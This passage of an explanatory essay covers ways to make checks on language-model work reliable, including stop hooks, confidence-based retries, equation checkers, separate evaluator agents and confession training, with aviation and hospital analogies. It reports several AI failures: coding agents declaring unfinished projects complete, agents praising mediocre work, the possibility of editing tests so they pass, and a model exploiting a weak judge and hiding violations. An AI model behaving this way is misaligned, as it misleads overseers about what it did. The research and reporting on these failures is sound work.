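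Telling the models whether their first answer was right showed more clearly where they fail. With this feedback, they kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would have fixed 33% of their wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 37%, while GPT-4o only matched chance. Llama and Mistral fixed about 17%, so they must often have repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong. For these two, better error detection would mainly prevent them from changing right answers.

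Most of the models in these studies are from 2022 to 2024. Tao and colleagues also ran the explanation task on two newer models, and accuracy on the second attempt fell by 0.4 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.1 points for GPT-5.2. GPT-5-mini had started at 97%, which left few errors to fix, but GPT-5.2 had more room to improve, starting at 84%.

Reasoning models have another reason to gain little from being asked to check, because they often recheck their work before giving a first answer. In CorrectBench, extra correction made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues count as a reasoning model because its training drew on R1's reasoning. A second check by the same model can help only with errors the first check missed, which are the ones the model is most likely to miss again.

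## How can checks be made reliable?

Airlines and hospitals decide in advance when a check happens, what it covers, who does it, and what follows if it finds a problem, rather than relying on pilots and nurses to remember to check their work. Developers face the same decisions when they build checks around a language model, and some of the ways checks fail in cockpits and hospital wards also occur in software.

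### What triggers a check

People often mean to do something and then forget. An if-then plan makes this less likely by tying the action to a particular moment, as in "when I finish the last question, I will check the units in every answer". In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997), students agreed to write a report about their Christmas Eve within two days. About three-quarters of those who had planned when and where to write it did so, compared with about a third of the others. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. The tests mostly concerned personal goals such as exercising or studying. They show that if-then plans help people start an action, but not that people who plan a check will carry it out well.

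Events tend to be better cues than times. Sellen and colleagues (1997) had people at work press a button on a badge, either at set times or whenever they were in a particular room. They remembered more often when the cue was the room, perhaps because a room is easy to notice, while a set time can pass with nothing to mark it.

For a coding agent, a natural time to trigger a check is when it tries to finish. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to the company's coding agent Claude Code, warns that Claude stops when the work "looks done". Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) reports that in projects spanning multiple sessions, a later agent saw that earlier ones had made progress and declared the job finished. According to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Claude also marked features as complete after some testing, but without trying them from start to finish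 as a user would. Anthropic's remedy included a progress file and a list of features that all start out marked as failing, so a new agent can see what remains without judging whether the project looks complete.

A user can also ask Claude in the prompt to run the tests before it stops, but Claude may overlook the request, especially if it is in a long file of instructions. For anything that must happen every time, the guide recommends a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a set point. When Claude tries to end its turn, the hook can run the tests and send Claude back to work if any fail. If the hook blocks Claude from stopping eight times in a row, Claude Code lets the turn end anyway. Anthropic doesn't report how often each method fails, so this is advice from experience rather than experimental evidence. Still, a hook removes one cause of missed checks, because the check no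 longer depends on Claude deciding to make it.

Checking everything takes a lot of computation, so some systems let the model choose which problems to check. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) had two small models sort questions into easy ones, which they answered directly, and hard ones, which they worked through with a longer procedure. On questions about finding and correcting logical inconsistencies, Llama 3 8B scored 68% when it always used the procedure and 57% when it chose when to use it. The researchers suspect that the model mistook short but difficult questions for easy ones.

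*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* describes a system that also uses the model's confidence after it has answered. The system runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works as follows:

1. Before solving a problem, Sonnet rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer, and gives a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. Sonnet solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer and explains the rating.
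3. A decision rule uses the two ratings to accept the answer or call for another attempt. The researchers fitted this rule in advance to 100 other problems with known answers, using a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two groups of data points.
4. In a retry, Sonnet sees its earlier answers, its confidence ratings and the reasons for them, but not its earlier reasoning. The prompt tells it to try a different approach. It can make up to four attempts.
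5. If there are several attempts, a fresh agent picks one. It sees the reasoning and answer from each attempt in random order, but no confidence ratings, and it can't write a new answer.

The system raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions covering expert-level science, programming and problems with images. All of the gain came from questions where Sonnet's confidence in its first answer was low or medium.

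| Confidence in the first answer | Accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy with the retry system |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

A third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the system did not improve accuracy on them. It triggers a retry when Sonnet is asked about its confidence and reports doubt, so it can't help with wrong answers for which Sonnet reports high confidence.

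A smaller test on 100 problems gives mixed evidence on whether the confidence ratings matter. First answers that the rule accepted were right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when the software stopped at random, so the rule was good at identifying correct first answers. But the full system scored 47.0% on these problems, and random retries with the same average number of attempts scored 45.7%, a difference far too small to rule out chance. Much of the system's benefit could therefore come from having several attempts and a selector.

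The rule also works only if the model's ratings are informative. The researchers examined nine models but ran the full system only on Sonnet, whose ratings were the most reliable.

### What evidence the check uses

A trigger guarantees that a check takes place in name, but not that it is thorough. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals worldwide, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. When Ontario hospitals adopted surgical checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that deaths barely changed across 101 hospitals, from 0.71% to 0.65%. Both studies compared periods before and after the change, so other differences between the periods could have affected the results. Some Ontario teams may have completed the form without doing much of the checking it was meant to prompt, which could explain why the results differed.

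For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) observed crews on 60 ordinary airline flights and recorded about 900 departures from procedure, or about 15 per flight. Some pilots ran checklists from memory, skipped items, or gave the correct response without looking at the instrument. Habit partly explains these lapses. After finding a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights, a pilot may respond without looking, or may look and see the expected position even when the switch is set wrong.

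A model can also give the expected response without checking, as ChatGPT seems to have done when it approved nearly all its solutions in the *Self-Refine* experiments. People who supervise agents have the same weakness. Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic warns that by about the tenth request, users are approving without reviewing.

Requiring a result from outside the model makes it harder for the model to answer a check with what it expects to be true. Anthropic advises users to have Claude show a test's output instead of just reporting that the test passed. An agent could still make a test pass by changing the test, so Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends a hook that stops the agent from editing test files while it fixes the code.

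Mathematics offers plenty of outside evidence, because a program can test many equations as soon as a model writes them. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) introduces a checker that does this while the model is still working. It looks for completed equations in the text, skipping definitions and equations the model is trying to solve. It then substitutes numbers for the variables and compares the two sides. If the model writes (x + 2)² = x² + 4, for example, setting x to 1 gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no language model.

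The researchers tested it on three models with 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, such as integrals, and ran each problem five times with and without the checker.

| Model | Accuracy without the checker | Accuracy with the checker | Answers with at least one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

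This improvement required the models to write only 6% to 7% more text. But the checker found a false equation in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. It tests each equation separately, without using the problem statement. In Reason's terms, it can catch a slip in the algebra but not the mistake of choosing the wrong method and applying it correctly. For example, if a student forgot the square root in a standard error and wrote 12 / 36 = 0.33, the checker would accept the answer because the division is correct.

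Structured prompts give a model a procedure but no outside evidence. Elenjical and colleagues based their prompt on the psychologist Ann Brown's division of self-regulation into planning, monitoring and evaluation. They instructed the model to outline a plan, check its reasoning for errors as it worked, and review the result. On grade-school mathematics, this lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.7% to 69.6%. On the questions about inconsistencies, it raised Llama's accuracy from 53% to 68%, but asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 75%. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored about the same on grade-school mathematics with or without the structured prompt.

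The structured prompt did better when people judged Qwen's reasoning. Among responses that contained an error, the model improved its answer in 12 of 24 cases with this prompt and 7 of 43 with the others. The samples are small, and 20 of the 43 responses came from prompts that asked for a direct answer, which gave the model less opportunity to show a correction. Without those 20, the model improved its answer in 6 of 23 cases with the other prompts.

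The raters also found responses to the structured prompt more trustworthy in 84% of the comparisons where they had a preference. Some of the comparisons came from grade-school mathematics, where the prompt hardly changed Qwen's accuracy, so visible checking may increase people's trust more than accuracy.

*Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) reports a more favorable result for a similar procedure. Llama 3.1 8B rated a problem's difficulty, chose one of 20 strategies, solved the problem and scored its own solution. If the score was too low, it started again, with up to three attempts in all. It solved 75.4% of 659 grade-school problems, compared with 68.4% for Self-Refine, but took 37% longer than Self-Refine. GPT-4 had supplied the list of strategies, so the smaller model had some outside help. Oh also didn't test a plain prompt. With a plain prompt, the slightly older Llama in Elenjical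 and colleagues' study scored 80.7% on problems from the same collection, so Oh's baselines may have been weak.

### How independent the check is

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), nurses who double-checked in pairs caught a wrong vial 100% of the time, while nurses who checked alone caught it 54% of the time. Finding a wrong dose required redoing a calculation, and 33% caught it with a double check, compared with 9% alone. The study had just 43 pairs of nurses, so the difference for doses could be due to chance.

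The results from ordinary wards are weaker. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses to children in hospital. Where the rules required a double check, the nurses nearly always did one, but only about 1% of these checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the result, such as the dose she had calculated. These checks were not clearly associated with fewer errors.

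A second check can help much less when both checkers miss the same errors. Suppose each of two nurses misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. Now suppose both nurses always miss the same 5% of errors, perhaps because a label is misleading, and each independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each nurse still misses about 10% overall, but more than 5% of errors now get past both. The second check catches about half of what the first one missed, instead of nine-tenths.

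Two copies of one language model are likely to share many errors, because they have the same knowledge and gaps. The retry system hides the earlier reasoning, which reduces the influence of one attempt on the next. In the test on 100 problems, accuracy was 47% with the reasoning hidden and 40% with it visible. This fits the idea that a model gets stuck on its first approach, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

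The researchers hide Sonnet's confidence from the selector because it does little to show which of several attempts at the same problem is right. In one example, Sonnet had to name the present-day province where a Ming general first suffered a major defeat in Vietnam. It gave four different provinces in four attempts, so a vote would have tied, but the selector read the reasoning and picked the correct answer.

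Better selection would fix only a small share of the remaining errors. Over the whole test, at least one attempt was right for 62.2% of questions, and the selector passed over a right answer on about 5% of all questions. On about 38%, every attempt was wrong, so no selector could have helped.

Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee an improvement either, because the checker still has to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison, Sonnet wrote four answers to every question and a separately trained scoring model chose one. At least one of the four was right for 60.5% of questions, but the chosen answer was right for only 49.8%, barely more than if Sonnet had answered once. On the problems with images, accuracy fell from 36.1% to 34.0%.

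Separating the checker from the worker may make it easier to adjust how critical the checker is. In an engineering post from March 2026, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is obviously mediocre. An engineer had a second agent judge the work by using each application in a browser, as a person would. At first this evaluator was also too lenient. It found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its instructions. He found this much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

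A fresh reviewer also avoids some of the effect of role labels, because the work isn't presented as its own earlier text. But it loses useful context. If it sees only the changed code and a list of requirements, it can't tell whether there is a good reason for an odd-looking line.

A checker can also have different incentives from the worker, even when both are the same model. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer when a system message requested one. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model doesn't lower that reward by admitting it cheated.

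To test this, the researchers trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, possibly because describing what it did is easier than inventing a false account that fits the evidence.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed may be much higher. The model would have confessed to 91% of its violations if it broke its instructions in half of the responses, but to only 78% if it did so in a fifth.

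Most of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. Confession training therefore seems to help most when a model has detected a problem but did not report it in its answer.

### What happens after a flag

Someone can notice an error and still fail to stop it. In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which the crew's actions had contributed, and found that in 31 of them crew members had failed to adequately monitor or challenge one another's errors. A first officer may see a captain's error and hesitate to speak, or speak too mildly to change anything. Airlines now train crews to challenge each other and specify when the monitoring pilot should take over.

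Software can force a model to respond to an error. When the live checker finds a false equation, it stops the model, deletes whatever came after that line and adds a note in the model's own voice. The note begins with "Wait", marks the line as wrong and includes the two numbers that don't match, but not the correct line. The model then only has to fix the error. The deleted text averaged fewer than 16 tokens, because the checker usually caught the error before the model had built much on it.

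Even with this help, the models often failed. Of the answers that were wrong without the checker and contained a false equation, 21% to 51% came out right with it, depending on the model. Some of these would probably have come out right on a second run anyway, so a fairer measure of the benefit is the change in accuracy among all answers that the checker flagged, which was a rise of 6 to 10 percentage points. The correction helped Qwen3-30B most on problems that it already solved on only some attempts, and did little on problems that it lacked the ability to solve.

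The checker also flags many answers that would have turned out right. In runs without corrections, it flagged at least 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 38% of the model's answers were wrong, so it must have flagged at least about a quarter of the right ones. Some of these flags probably marked real slips that the model later fixed. Others may have been false alarms, because an equation can hold only under the problem's assumptions. For example, √(x²) = x is true if x is positive but false for the negative numbers that the checker might try. A check helps only if it fixes more answers than it spoils, and this one did for all three models. A limit of three corrections per problem keeps the checker from interrupting endlessly.

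Language-model reviewers need limits too. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that an agent that tries to fix every one will add needless code. It recommends asking only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements. In signal-detection terms, this raises the criterion, so the reviewer may leave out some real errors that it rates as minor.

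When a flag is less certain, the response to it can be milder. The retry system adds other attempts alongside a doubtful answer and lets the selector keep the first one. The drop in accuracy on high-confidence questions suggests that even this does some harm. A confession leaves the answer unchanged and lets a person or another program decide what to do. That suits cases where a false alarm would be harmful, but it helps only if someone reads the report and acts on it.

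### What the checks cost

The retry system costs $0.78 per question, compared with $0.29 for a single answer. The researchers also tested other ways of using more computation with Sonnet. The last column below shows the extra cost per additional right answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost of each extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 48.3% | $0.29 | |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | $0.45 | $4 |
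| Longer reasoning, by adding cues such as "Wait" | 51.5% | $0.67 | $12 |
| Four answers, with a scoring model to choose | 49.8% | $1.32 | $69 |
| Four answers, with a language model to combine them | 53.7% | $1.42 | $21 |
| Retry system | 56.9% | $0.78 | $6 |

The retry system was the most accurate and cost about half as much as the methods that always wrote four answers. Self-Refine improved accuracy less but cost $0.33 less per question, so moving from it to the retry system costs about $7 for each additional right answer. That is worth paying if a wrong answer would waste an engineer's afternoon, but not if the user can see at a glance that the answer is wrong. These costs are approximate. On the science questions, Self-Refine supposedly cost less than a single answer, even though it starts by writing one.

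Checks on a whole project can cost far more. The Anthropic engineer asked both a single agent and a system with a planner, a builder and an evaluator to write a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but its games didn't respond to the player's input. The full system produced a working game, but its run cost more than 20 times as much. This was one comparison, and the planner had also expanded the request into a much longer specification, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from checking.

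The value of a check also changes with the model. After moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the engineer found that the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the new model did reliably by itself. It still caught serious gaps in harder work, such as a record button in a music program that switched on and off but recorded nothing. Developers therefore need to retest their checks with each new model, on both correct and faulty work, to see whether the errors caught still justify the cost and the false alarms.
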